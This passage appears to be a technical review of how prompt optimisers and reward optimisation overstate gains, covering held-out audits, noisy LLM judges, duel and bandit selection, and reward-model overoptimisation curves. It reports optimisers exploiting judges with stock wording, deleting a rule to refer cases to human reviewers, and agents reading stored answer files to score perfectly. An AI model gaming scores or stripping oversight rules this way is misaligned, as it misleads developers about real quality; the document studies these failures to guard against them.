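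Rejecting good rewrites can worsen the final result of a run. On TREC, the first rewrites of the one-sentence prompt brought large real gains, but the McNemar test rejected most of them. It accepted two changes in eight runs with the smaller model, which ended 7.4 points below greedy acceptance, and one in eight runs with the larger model, which ended 12.3 points below. Select-then-confirm makes a noisier choice because it compares four rewrites on only eight items.

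The stricter rules also had less to correct in complete runs. These runs reused the same items, whereas isolated decisions used fresh ones, so a prompt that had scored high by luck may already have been hard to replace under greedy acceptance. The statistical guarantees of McNemar and PACE don't carry over to complete runs, because they apply to one fixed candidate on fresh items. The Bayes gate also depended on its pilot, and on GSM8K, where the pilot was a single run, it ended 5.7 points below greedy acceptance.

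The gate's average result has a 95% interval from −4.3 to +0.1 points, so the gate is unlikely to help much on these tasks. PACE itself is untested over whole runs. In exploratory runs with 16 items on TREC and Banking77, a related betting test accepted no changes. Rejecting every change did no harm on Banking77 but gave up all of the available gain on TREC.

### Checking the result on unused items

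Developers can get an unbiased estimate of a gain, without changing how the loop accepts rewrites, by scoring the starting and current instructions on items the loop has never used for selection. Hu and Tang did this after 19 rounds with 64 items. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number a 16-item loop uses to score its rewrites.

Across 151 runs with 16 selection items, the loops' own reports were 10.8 points too high on average, with a typical (root mean square) error of 15.5 points. The 64-item audit removed the bias and reduced the typical error to 5.7 points. That is still almost as large as the average real gain of 6.2 points, so one audit of this size can detect a badly inflated report but can't confirm a small improvement. Detecting gains of a few points on these tasks would take a few hundred items. For loops with 256 selection items, a 64-item audit was unbiased but less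 accurate than the loop's own report, with a typical error of 6.7 points against 4.7.

Correcting the reported result using the loop's own records requires no extra evaluations but works less well. Hu and Tang shrank each accepted rewrite's lead over the other rewrites in its round according to its estimated reliability. This removed most of the average bias but left a typical error of 10.7 points. The correction was too large on TREC, where the first gains were real, and too small on the other tasks, because all the rewrites in a round share the error in the incumbent's score.

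SIREN, another method from 2026, is designed for reporting performance after a search that has reused benchmark items. According to Hu and Tang, it uses held-out splits to estimate the performance of the whole procedure of tuning and then deploying a prompt, and its guarantees assume a fixed shortlist of candidates. Both approaches need items that play no part in the search. A developer who audits ten prompts and deploys the one with the best audit score has used the audit items for selection.

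### Why other studies found different effects

Three other studies from 2026 compared selection scores with held-out results, and their findings look inconsistent at first. *SPLICE* (Acharya, Studans and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimiser that edits a prompt section by section and can freeze sections that must not change. It scores each candidate once, keeps that score, and makes each prompt compete with its own rewrites, so the best recorded validation score can't fall. The prompt's quality still can, because a candidate that scored high by luck keeps that score for the rest of the run.

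In three runs on SST-5, a task of rating the sentiment of film reviews on five levels, accuracy rose from 54.0% to 59.9% on the validation items the search used to select prompts. Test accuracy rose from 56.2% to 56.3%.

The alternative is to rescore every candidate on fresh examples each round. Acharya and colleagues work out how many examples this would need. Suppose the search keeps $W$ prompts and writes $k$ rewrites of each. With independent batches, the chance that the best true accuracy falls by more than $\varepsilon$ in one round stays below $\delta$ if the number of examples per candidate is at least

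$$n = \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{W(1+k)}{\delta}$$

With four prompts, three rewrites of each and a 5% risk, it takes 145 examples to rule out a loss of 20 points and about 58,000 to rule out a loss of one point. These worst-case figures explain why the optimiser keeps its old scores, though real searches probably need fewer examples.

Some gains carry over to new items. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) tested GEPA and SkillOpt, an optimiser that edits a document of advice placed before the task, in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*. They used HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and the competition problems of MATH-500, again with fixed scoring rules. For the runs with DeepSeek V4 Flash, they also simulated how large a gain luck alone would produce. They took the score differences between the selected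 prompt and the starting one on each item, subtracted the average difference, flipped signs at random to simulate as many candidates as the optimiser had tried, and kept the best. The table gives the results in points.

| Run | Selection items | Gain on the selection set | Median gain from luck | 95th percentile of gains from luck | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 100 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 4.6 | −0.6 |
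| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 100 | 0.8 | 5.9 | 9.1 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 50 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 9.8 | 0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 100 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 5.6 |

Only the gain that exceeded the simulated range for luck carried over to new items. SkillOpt and GEPA both gained 6.0 points, but luck could explain more of SkillOpt's gain because it compared 20 candidates on 50 items, while GEPA compared three on 100. The simulation probably overstates the role of luck somewhat, because it treats candidates as independent, whereas rewrites of one prompt tend to succeed or fail on the same items. GEPA's selection gains use a combined score that includes format and completed calls, so they aren't strictly comparable with the held-out figures.

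Results with a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, followed the same pattern on MATH-500, where GEPA gained 7.6 points on held-out problems. On HotpotQA, GEPA returned the starting prompt unchanged. SkillOpt's reported gain there was 15.6 points, but it lost 3.2 on the test items. The selection runs probably differed from the test runs in some way besides the choice of items, and luck with the items is unlikely to explain so large a reversal. The run's starting score on the selection set was 62.0, while the baseline prompt scored 82.2 on the test set, a gap far too wide for chance differences between sets of this size. Each result comes from one optimisation run, so the study can't show how often either optimiser would succeed.

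*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, a study of worst-group gains, shows how a test set can lose its independence when it is used to pick the best prompt. The study compared prompts from several optimisers, along with simple edits of the starting prompt, on the test data and looked at the best one. On CivilComments, where a model must recognise toxic comments, the best of 36 prompts raised accuracy for the worst-scoring identity group by 1.9 points, less than the 2.7 points expected by chance from the best of 36 equally good prompts. On MultiNLI, which asks whether one sentence contradicts another, the best of 33 prompts gained 3.8 points against 1.4 expected by chance, so at least part of that gain was real.

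The same study found no detectable loss from the optimisers' own selection. That result covers 12 runs on one benchmark, and the test could exclude only losses above 1.1 points. More importantly, it concerns regret (the quality lost by a wrong choice), whereas the SPLICE runs and Hu and Tang's loops showed overstatement (inflated scores).

Noise alone is enough to produce overstatement, but regret also requires candidates that differ in true quality. Nearly equal candidates would explain why the worst-group study found no loss. They would also explain the SPLICE runs, where the starting prompt already scored about as well as most published optimisers do on SST-5, so the search could find little beyond lucky scores. MIPROv2's candidates on TREC did differ, so a noisy choice among them produced regret. On MATH-500, the starting prompt left an obvious weakness to fix. Giummarra and colleagues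 examined the 18 problems on which GEPA's prompt corrected DeepSeek's answers. In 12 of them, the model had previously run out of space before giving an answer, and in the other six it had given the right answer in the wrong format. Improvements like these are large and consistent enough to detect despite the noise.

### What a noisy judge would add

In all of these experiments a fixed rule scores the answers, so most of the noise comes from the choice of items and some from the task model. In Hu and Tang's GSM8K runs, up to 9.8% of the results for the same starting instruction differed between two runs, because the model's outputs are not exactly reproducible on a busy server.

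A judge that sometimes changes its verdict adds error to every item. Suppose two prompts are about equally good and get different results on one item in ten. With a fixed scoring rule and 16 items, the difference between their scores has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.1/16}$, or 7.9 points. Now suppose a judge gives pass-or-fail verdicts that match the rule on 90% of calls and are wrong at random on the rest. The variance per item becomes

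$$0.8^2 \times 0.1 + 2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.244$$

The first term is smaller than before because random errors shrink the measured differences, so a true gain of 5 points shows up as 4 on average. The second term is the noise from the two judge calls. The standard error rises to 12.3 points with 16 items, and from 4.0 to 6.2 points in a 64-item audit. Telling the two prompts apart as reliably as before would take nearly four times as many items.

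Scoring more items reduces this random error but not a consistent flaw in the scoring. Acharya and colleagues built such a flaw into a version of SST-5. Their prompt included a rule to refer any text containing "film" or "movie" to a human reviewer, but the scoring gave credit only for sentiment labels, so a model that obeyed the rule lost points on 26% of the examples. When the optimiser could edit the rule, it deleted or reworded it in 73% to 98% of candidates, depending on how the prompt was set up, and compliance on the test set fell from 96.5% to between 0% and 1.4%. When the rule was frozen, the optimiser rewrote the sections around it, and compliance still fell to 66.8%. Prompts with an editable rule scored about 10 points higher on validation than prompts with a frozen one, but about 17 points lower on a test that gave credit for correct referrals.

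## How prompts exploit a judge, and how prompt scoring can be made steadier

Random error in the scoring can mislead an optimiser that edits prompts, and a consistent flaw can reward it for the wrong edits. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) had to deal with both problems in *RLPROMPT*. Their optimiser, RLPrompt, used reinforcement learning to train a small network to write prompts of two or five tokens for a language model with fixed weights.

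### Steadying the reward in 2022

One of RLPrompt's tasks was to rewrite negative reviews as positive ones and vice versa. Learned models scored each rewrite for how well it kept the content and how strongly it showed the new style. These rewards were unstable partly because sentences differ in difficulty. Some need only a word or two changed, so a poor prompt could score higher on an easy sentence than a good prompt did on a hard one.

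Deng and colleagues therefore tried a batch of prompts on each input $x$ and converted the rewards to z-scores, which measure how far each prompt $p$ lies above or below the batch average for that input:

$$z(p,x) = \frac{R(p,x) - \text{mean}_{p'}\,R(p',x)}{\text{std}_{p'}\,R(p',x)}$$

An invented example with three prompts and two sentences shows the effect.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
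|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sentence, reward | 86 | 88 | 90 |
| Easy sentence, z-score | −1.2 | 0 | +1.2 |
| Hard sentence, reward | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Hard sentence, z-score | −1.2 | 0 | +1.2 |

The worst result on the easy sentence has a raw reward of 86, far above the 50 for the best result on the hard one. The z-scores remove that difference. Five training runs with z-scores reached higher rewards and varied less between random seeds than five runs without them. Without z-scores, training collapsed so easily that the researchers had to rescale the reward to make the comparison.

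GRPO uses the same formula, with the same drawback that a spread of 4 points counts as much as a spread of 20. The formula also can't correct an evaluator that overrates a particular kind of output.

RLPrompt's classification tasks needed a different fix. Deng and colleagues warned that if the reward is the probability the model gives to the correct label, an optimiser could find prompts that push the model towards one class whatever the input. Suppose a task has four equally common classes. A prompt that makes the model certain of the same class every time is right 25% of the time and earns an average reward of 0.25. A more useful prompt might leave the model less certain but right 70% of the time, with the correct label given a probability of 0.30 when the model is right and 0.10 when it is wrong. Its average reward is 0.24, which is lower than the useless prompt's.

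The researchers instead rewarded the gap between the correct label's probability and the highest probability of any other label, which is negative whenever the model is wrong. The one-class prompt then averages −0.5 and the hesitant one about −0.01, if the other labels share the remaining probability equally. This piecewise reward multiplied the gap by one constant for correct answers and another for wrong ones. In this example, the one-class prompt would score higher again if the constant for correct answers were more than about 3.4 times the constant for wrong ones.

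Many of the prompts that RLPrompt found were gibberish, such as "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either", but they were not necessarily exploiting the scorers. Five annotators rated 100 of the rewritten reviews, and those from the optimised prompts averaged 4.63 out of 5, compared with 4.49 for those from hand-written prompts. A prompt's wording doesn't reliably show whether people will like its outputs or only the judge will.

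### Higher scores without better work

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes eleven ways that scoring failed during several months of automated prompt optimisation in a production system. Most of the work was reviewing contracts and checking them against company policy.

In one case, an agent had to explain why a contract clause broke a rule, and a judge decided whether the explanation matched a human reviewer's. The judge gave too much weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser exploited this by changing the agent's prompt so that every explanation opened with stock wording full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding defects did not change. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns that systems can learn to match the keywords of a scoring rubric if the judge's prompt reveals it. Hiding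 the rubric would probably not have been enough here, because nothing in the edit history had pointed the optimiser towards those terms.

An optimiser can also exploit the software around a judge. In another loop, an optimiser rewrote the judge's prompt to bring its ratings of code closer to reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder, and the judge stopped producing ratings in the expected format. The program that read its output then silently recorded every rating as 3 out of 5. The reference ratings were closer on average to 3 than to the judge's original ratings, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop adopted the broken prompt. A person found the fault in an audit.

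Wahi also tuned a judge until it agreed exactly with the reference ratings on 80% of 15 code directories. On all 54 directories, the same judge agreed on 51.9%. If the 15 were among the 54, it matched about 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Tuning a judge on a few cases can therefore overstate how well it performs, as tuning a prompt on a few items can. A change of raters may also explain part of the drop, because engineers had rated the 15 directories and a calibrated language model had rated the other 39.

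These cases are one author's operational record, not a controlled experiment. Wahi ran each evaluation once, most of the test suites had fewer than 20 cases, and all the models came from one family. The record is evidence that such failures happen in practice, but not of how often. Wahi's *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares how prompt edits, selection among outputs and changes to a model's weights exploit scoring errors. It uses a small worked example to show that the same scoring defect can favour different behaviour under each method, depending on which outputs the method can reach, so a defence that works for one method may not work for another.

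### New topics, same judge

A larger study, *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026), tested whether gains on a judge-scored reward carry over to new tasks. It used GEPA to rewrite the two system prompts of an agent that searches a fixed collection of documents and writes a report with citations. Wrong answers earned no reward. The reward for a right answer combined four scores: whether the cited links existed, whether the sources were relevant, whether they supported the specific claims, and whether the citations had proper numbers. Language models judged relevance and support.

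The researchers used 24 tasks for training, 24 for validation and 500 for testing, with no topics shared between the sets. In the main run, the average reward rose from 0.672 to 0.874 on the validation tasks and from 0.702 to 0.781 on the test tasks. The 95% interval for the test gain of 0.079 runs from 0.051 to 0.107, which excludes zero, but the validation gain of 0.202 was about 2.6 times as large. Two more runs with other random seeds gained 0.130 and 0.112 on the test tasks.

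Memorisation could have explained the gap between validation and test gains, because nearly half of the winning prompts consisted of training questions with their answers. To check, Lumer and colleagues scored the original and optimised prompts on those questions. The optimised prompts gained only 0.090, hardly more than on unfamiliar topics, so the copied answers had brought little or no extra reward. The gap varied from 0.034 to 0.160 across the three runs. The researchers attribute it mainly to the winner's curse, which arose from selecting the best candidate on 24 tasks with a noisy judge.

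They also varied the scoring that GEPA received, with two runs per version. Scoring everything three times made the results more consistent between seeds, but the gain on new tasks was 0.059, compared with 0.075 for single scoring. When GEPA received only a total score, without separate scores and comments for links, relevance and support, results on new tasks fell by 0.021 on average. The detailed feedback apparently helped GEPA more than repeated scoring did, though two runs per version can't establish the size of these differences.

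A test on new tasks corrects for lucky selection, but it can't detect exploitation of the judge that scores it, because the judge's consistent errors remain in the average:

$$\text{measured gain} \;\approx\; \overline{\Delta q} + \overline{\Delta e_m}$$

where the bars denote averages over tasks, $\Delta q$ is the change in true quality and $\Delta e_m$ is the change in the judge's consistent error. A gain of 0.079 could be entirely real, or it could be 0.03 of better quality and 0.049 of wording that the judge overrates. A judge that rewards certain stock terms will reward them on new contracts too.

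Lumer and colleagues ran two small checks on the judges. One of the researchers labelled 45 citations by hand without seeing the judge's decisions, and the judge of factual support agreed with 80% of the labels. It was too lenient in seven of its nine errors. The researchers also rescored 12 test tasks with a judge from another company. The gain on these tasks was 0.129 with the new judge and 0.069 with the original judges. This result is reassuring but imprecise, because a gain measured on 12 tasks has a standard error of about 0.09 if those tasks varied as much as the full test set.

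### Choosing prompts through duels

Several methods try to make better use of a limited number of judge calls. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) presents one that needs no answer key. Two prompts are run on the same inputs, and a judge picks the better output for each input, with the order of the outputs shuffled. The optimiser keeps a table of wins and ranks prompts by Copeland score, the number of rivals each prompt beats more than half the time.

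Testing every pair thoroughly would take too many calls, so the optimiser chooses each duel with a method called double Thompson sampling:

1. It keeps the prompts that could still, on an optimistic reading of the results, beat the most rivals.
2. For each of these, it draws a plausible win rate against every rival at random. The more duels a pair has fought, the closer the draw lies to the observed rate. The prompt that wins the most of these imaginary contests enters the duel.
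3. Among the rivals that this prompt has not clearly beaten, it makes a second set of random draws and picks the one that looks strongest.
4. The two prompts compete on a batch of inputs, and the optimiser updates the table.

It also periodically rewrites the leading prompts and drops the weakest. The random draws favour duels between prompts whose ranking is still uncertain. If all win rates were equally likely beforehand, a prompt that has won 6 of 10 duels has about a 73% chance of being the better of the two. After 60 wins in 100, the chance is about 98%, and further duels between the pair would add little information.

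This reduces the random error in the choice of prompt. Direct comparison also removes error from how a judge uses its rating scale, and it led to better prompts than separate ratings in 7 of 8 tests. But it can't correct a consistent preference for the wrong output. On a reasoning task about geometric shapes, Llama-3.3-70B picked the right answer in only 59% of the cases where two prompts gave different answers. In a test with 20 prompts, the leading prompt stayed between sixth and eighth place in true accuracy, whereas with a perfect judge the method found the best prompt by the fourth round. More duels should gradually have averaged out independent errors, so at least some of the judge's errors were probably consistent. Replacing Llama with Claude 4.5 Sonnet raised the judge's accuracy to 87% and led to better prompts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour styles that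 the judge prefers.

### Dropping weak prompts early

*Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) treats choosing among a fixed set of prompts as a slot machine problem. Each arm pays out at random around an unknown average, and the player has a fixed number of pulls to find the best arm. Prompts are the arms, and each scored output is a pull. In the more familiar version of the problem, the player tries to earn as much as possible while playing, so methods for it keep returning to arms that already look good. A prompt optimiser gains nothing from high scores during the search, because only the final choice matters.

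One version of TRIPLE uses sequential halving. It divides the evaluation budget into equal phases, shares each phase equally among the remaining prompts, and drops the lower-scoring half at the end of each phase. With 16 prompts and 320 evaluations, there are four phases of 80, so each prompt gets 5 evaluations in the first phase, each of the surviving eight gets 10 in the second, and the last two get 40 each in the fourth. An equal split would give every prompt 20. If items' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the final two averages have a standard error of 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 for the equal split. The first cut is noisy, with a standard error of 8.9 points, so a good prompt can be dropped by bad luck. Another version, continuous rejection, can drop a prompt after any evaluation once the evidence against it is strong enough.

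On GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, these two versions improved on comparable selection methods by 3% to 16% on average. Like duels, they reduce random error where it affects the decision most, but they do not reduce systematic error. The winner's curse still applies to the final score, so a developer who wants to report the gain needs to measure it on unused items.

### Matching the sample to the noise

BudgetAPO, from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, decides how many items to use by measuring the noise first. It scores the starting prompt on 16 items and calculates the standard deviation of the scores, $\hat\sigma$. It then sets the number of items to

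$$s = \left(\frac{\hat\sigma}{\tau}\right)^2$$

where $\tau$ is the standard error it aims for, by default 10 points out of 100. The result can't go below 10 or above 30. On a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions, $\hat\sigma$ averaged 48 points and the rule chose about 23 items. On a steadier task with a $\hat\sigma$ of 23 points, the formula gave 5, so the minimum of 10 applied. The same items then serve for every comparison in the run.

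Scoring each prompt on more items makes the scores more precise but leaves fewer rounds of search. With 250 calls and two rewrites per round, an optimiser can run 11 rounds if it scores each prompt on 10 items, but only four if it uses 25. With the same number of calls, BudgetAPO averaged 63.5% across seven benchmarks and five models, while the best of five other optimisers averaged 61.5%. GEPA returned its starting prompt unchanged in 86% of runs, because its first validation pass can use up several hundred calls.

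These gains don't show that BudgetAPO measures prompts accurately. For each run in one analysis, Liu and colleagues compared the candidate prompts' scores on the selected items with their scores on 40 unused items. The median rank correlation was only 0.20, and the correlation was positive in 21 of 34 cases. Noise in the 40-item scores lowers this figure, so the true relationship is probably stronger. The chosen prompt still beat the average candidate by a median of 1.7 points. In one run, the optimiser proposed an identical prompt twice. It scored 76.6% the first time and 82.0% the second, and BudgetAPO accepted the repeat as an improvement.

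The rule therefore limits random error to a chosen level, and sometimes allows more noise in exchange for a longer search. Replacing it with a fixed 20 items lowered the HotpotQA score by 8.2 points, by far the rule's largest effect. BudgetAPO had used only 10 items there, so the benefit came with noisier scores and about twice as many rounds. All of these benchmarks used fixed scoring rules. If a judge did the scoring, the 16-item probe would pick up the judge's random errors as well as the differences between items, but a judge that consistently overrated every answer of a certain style could still look steady.

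### Scoring with a second judge

A second judge can reveal errors that are specific to the first. In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) optimised prompts for answering Swiss law exam questions. They used feedback from either a lenient judge, Qwen3-32B, or a stricter one, DeepSeek-V3. Both judges then scored the resulting prompts on 2,541 other questions. The table shows gains over the original prompt in points out of 100.

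| Model answering | Lenient feedback, lenient score | Lenient feedback, strict score | Strict feedback, strict score | Strict feedback, lenient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.45 | 7.17 | 3.40 | 2.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.20 | 3.50 | 2.79 | 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.51 | 3.92 | 4.72 | 3.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.74 | 12.06 | 5.97 | 5.77 |

Every gain persisted when the judge changed, so none came only from the first judge's peculiarities. Prompts written with strict feedback lost part of their gain when the lenient judge scored them. For three of the four models, the strict judge even gave higher scores to prompts written with lenient feedback than to those written with its own. Elganayni and colleagues found that strict feedback led to narrow rules about particular legal provisions, whereas lenient feedback led to general advice on structuring an answer. Each combination had only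 one optimisation run, so chance in the search could explain some of the difference.

Scoring with several judges worked less well in the single case tested. A prompt optimised for Qwen3-32B against a panel of judges raised the panel's score by 0.79 points and the lenient judge's score by 0.99, but lowered the strict judge's score by 0.78.

Using a second judge only to check the final prompt doesn't reduce random or systematic error during the search, but it can expose systematic error that the judges don't share. Averaging two judges throughout the search reduces random error and some of the unshared systematic error, but the optimiser can still exploit the errors that remain. In either case, agreement between judges doesn't establish quality. For example, one optimised legal prompt allowed the model to omit Swiss legal citations unless the question asked for them. Two language models can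 both approve of the resulting answers, but a law examiner is needed to determine whether they deserve more marks.

### Checks that a judge can't overrule

Deterministic checks are rules that a program applies the same way every time. In Wahi's system, a program examines each proposed edit before a language model reviews it. The program limits the number of edits and added examples, searches for new instructions to read files or run commands, and confirms that the edited prompt still loads and asks for the same output format. The language model can't overrule the program's rejection. The system applies an edit that passes both stages, reruns the tests, and reverses the edit if the pass rate falls.

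Some test suites also contain a canary, a case whose reference answer no honest analysis would produce, so a perfect score triggers an investigation. Wahi adopted the idea after agents with access to stored answer files scored 100% on 47 contract cases, including one that was accidentally impossible to solve. Without access to the files, the agent scored 68.1%.

Over about 50 rounds of optimisation, Wahi counts 13 rejections and reversals. Six were edits that the reviewing model had approved but that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. These reversals depended on test scores, so they were only as reliable as the scoring. Two edits broke the limit on examples, which Wahi attributes to instructions that had allowed the optimiser more examples than the program did. The count overstates what the automatic checks achieved, because it also includes the placeholder rubric, which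 Wahi elsewhere says a human audit caught.

Such checks don't reduce random error, and they prevent only the systematic failures that someone has thought to define. A format check would have stopped the broken judge prompt, but the stock wording that tripled the explanation score broke none of these rules. A separate measure that doesn't depend on the judge can expose this kind of exploitation. In Wahi's policy tests, a program also compares the agent's decision on each clause with the human reviewer's. If the judge's score for explanations rises sharply while the decisions get no more accurate, a person needs to read the new explanations before the prompt is put into use.

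## How true quality changes with optimisation pressure

A prompt optimiser can reach only the outputs that a fixed model will produce in response to some instruction. Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning change the distribution of outputs directly. Researchers can increase the amount of optimisation in small steps, so they can plot true quality against it and see where quality stops rising.

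The usual measure of optimisation pressure is the KL divergence of the optimised policy from the starting policy. For best-of-n, it follows from how selection works. Rank all possible outputs for an input by proxy score, and let $u$ be the share of outputs that a given output beats. One sample is equally likely to land anywhere in this ranking, while the best of $n$ samples has density $n u^{n-1}$. An output at the very top therefore becomes $n$ times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the selected outputs gives

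$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula gives 1.84 nats for 16 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. Once the number of samples $n$ is large, each doubling of $n$ adds about 0.7 nats. Tied scores make the true value lower than the formula's.

### Rise and fall against a gold reward model

Human ratings are too expensive to collect at every point on such a curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI replaced them with scores from a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the higher-scoring output as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and scored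 its outputs with the gold model.

Gold scores rose at first and later fell. The researchers fitted one curve to best-of-n and another to reinforcement learning with PPO, both as functions of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. Both curves start at zero, the starting policy's average score.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ | $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$ |
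| Distance at the peak | $d = \alpha/2\beta$ | $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | $d = \alpha/\beta$ | $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how quickly quality improves early on, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the improvement diminishes. Each method has its own pair of coefficients. The researchers attribute $\beta$ mostly to the reward model's failures on outputs unlike its training data. They attribute the gap between $\alpha$ and the steeper slope of the proxy score to selection for noise.

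If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-n, quality peaks at $d = 2.5$, or 6.25 nats, with a gain of 1.25. Reaching that peak takes about 1,400 samples. Losing the whole gain would take 25 nats, or roughly 200 billion samples, so in practice best-of-n with this proxy could lose some of its gain but would never end up worse than no selection. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. Without a penalty, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

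The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data on up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve has weaker support. Its slope at the origin is infinite, so it can't hold for very small amounts of training, but the alternatives the researchers tried extrapolated worse or needed another coefficient.

Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, so quality peaked later and higher. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the smaller policy and gained less, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

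KL divergence is a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Reinforcement learning increased it far more for the same improvement, partly because training can change a policy in ways that affect neither the gold score nor the proxy score. When the researchers plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

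These smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and the gold score for a single prompt can fall and then rise again. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer that one small proxy scored highest among 10 samples was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 samples, the top answer was a muddled description of a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The experiments also measure only the gap between the proxy and the gold model. If the gold model itself gives high scores to something that people dislike, true quality peaks earlier than these curves suggest.

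The reinforcement learning curve also gives a prediction about retraining the reward model during the run. If developers cover the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model and the same coefficients each time, the total gain is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\Big) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k$$

The extra term grows with $\beta$, so retraining would help most where quality would otherwise fall fastest. The researchers did not test this prediction. It must fail for very large $k$ because the curve is wrong at very short distances.

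### How much gain the data can support

Proxies trained on more comparisons did better in the OpenAI experiments, but $\alpha$ and $\beta$ followed no clean trend with the amount of data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a trend from a simplified model and then looked for it in real reward models.

In their model, the true rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response suits a given prompt with probability $p$. The developer has $M$ comparisons between pairs that were chosen without knowledge of the rewards, and may use a policy with an expected KL divergence of at most $K$. Whatever the developer does with the comparisons, the average gain over the starting policy satisfies

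$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The limit from $K$ rests on a standard inequality. For any function $f$ and any two distributions, the average of $f$ under $P$ is at most $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) + \log \mathbb{E}_Q[e^f]$. Take $P$ as the optimised policy, $Q$ as the starting policy and $f = t(R-\mu)$, where $R$ is the reward of the chosen response and $t$ is any positive number. The starting policy chooses without regard to reward, so $R$ is normal under $Q$ and the last term is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. This gives

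$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

and the right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The limit from $M$ comes from counting. The comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, of which at most $2pM$ on average suit the prompt. They contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. The gain therefore can't exceed the expected value of $Z$, the largest advantage over $\mu$ among the compared responses that suit the prompt, or zero if none has an advantage. The exponential of a maximum is at most the sum of the exponentials, and the zero adds 1 to that sum. Averaging over the rewards and taking logarithms gives

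$$\log \mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}] \;\le\; \log(1+2pM) + \frac{(t\sigma)^2}{2}$$

By Jensen's inequality, $t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]$ is at most the left-hand side. Dividing by $t$ gives an upper bound on $\mathbb{E}[Z]$ of the same form as before, with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$, and choosing the $t$ that minimises this bound gives the result.

Aouad and colleagues also show how to get close to the upper bound. A developer can pick about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, compare every pair to rank them, and choose the highest-ranked of a random subset of about $e^K$ suitable ones. When $K$ and $p\sqrt{2M}$ are large, the gain is within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of the upper bound. Noisy labels do not change the bound, but they can increase the number of comparisons needed to approach it.

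For best-of-n, the upper limit set by the KL divergence $K$ is close to what a perfect scorer achieves. With 16 samples, $K$ is 1.84 nats, so no method with the same divergence can gain more than $\sqrt{2 \times 1.84} = 1.92$ standard deviations. Choosing the best of 16 normal draws gains 1.77 on average.

| Samples | KL divergence (nats) | Upper bound on the gain | Gain with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
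| 4 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.92 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44 | 3.24 |

The theorem limits the gain but does not predict a fall, since the bound stays flat once $K$ exceeds $\log(1+2pM)$. The proof also uses an ideal proxy, which scores each response at its expected true reward given the comparisons, so raising that score can't lower expected quality. The decline in the OpenAI experiments therefore depends on real proxies overrating some outputs, which the theorem does not cover. Aouad and colleagues advise setting $K$ near $\log(pM)$, because a larger $K$ risks overoptimisation and brings no further gain. The advice is reasonable, but the theorem proves only that there is no further gain.

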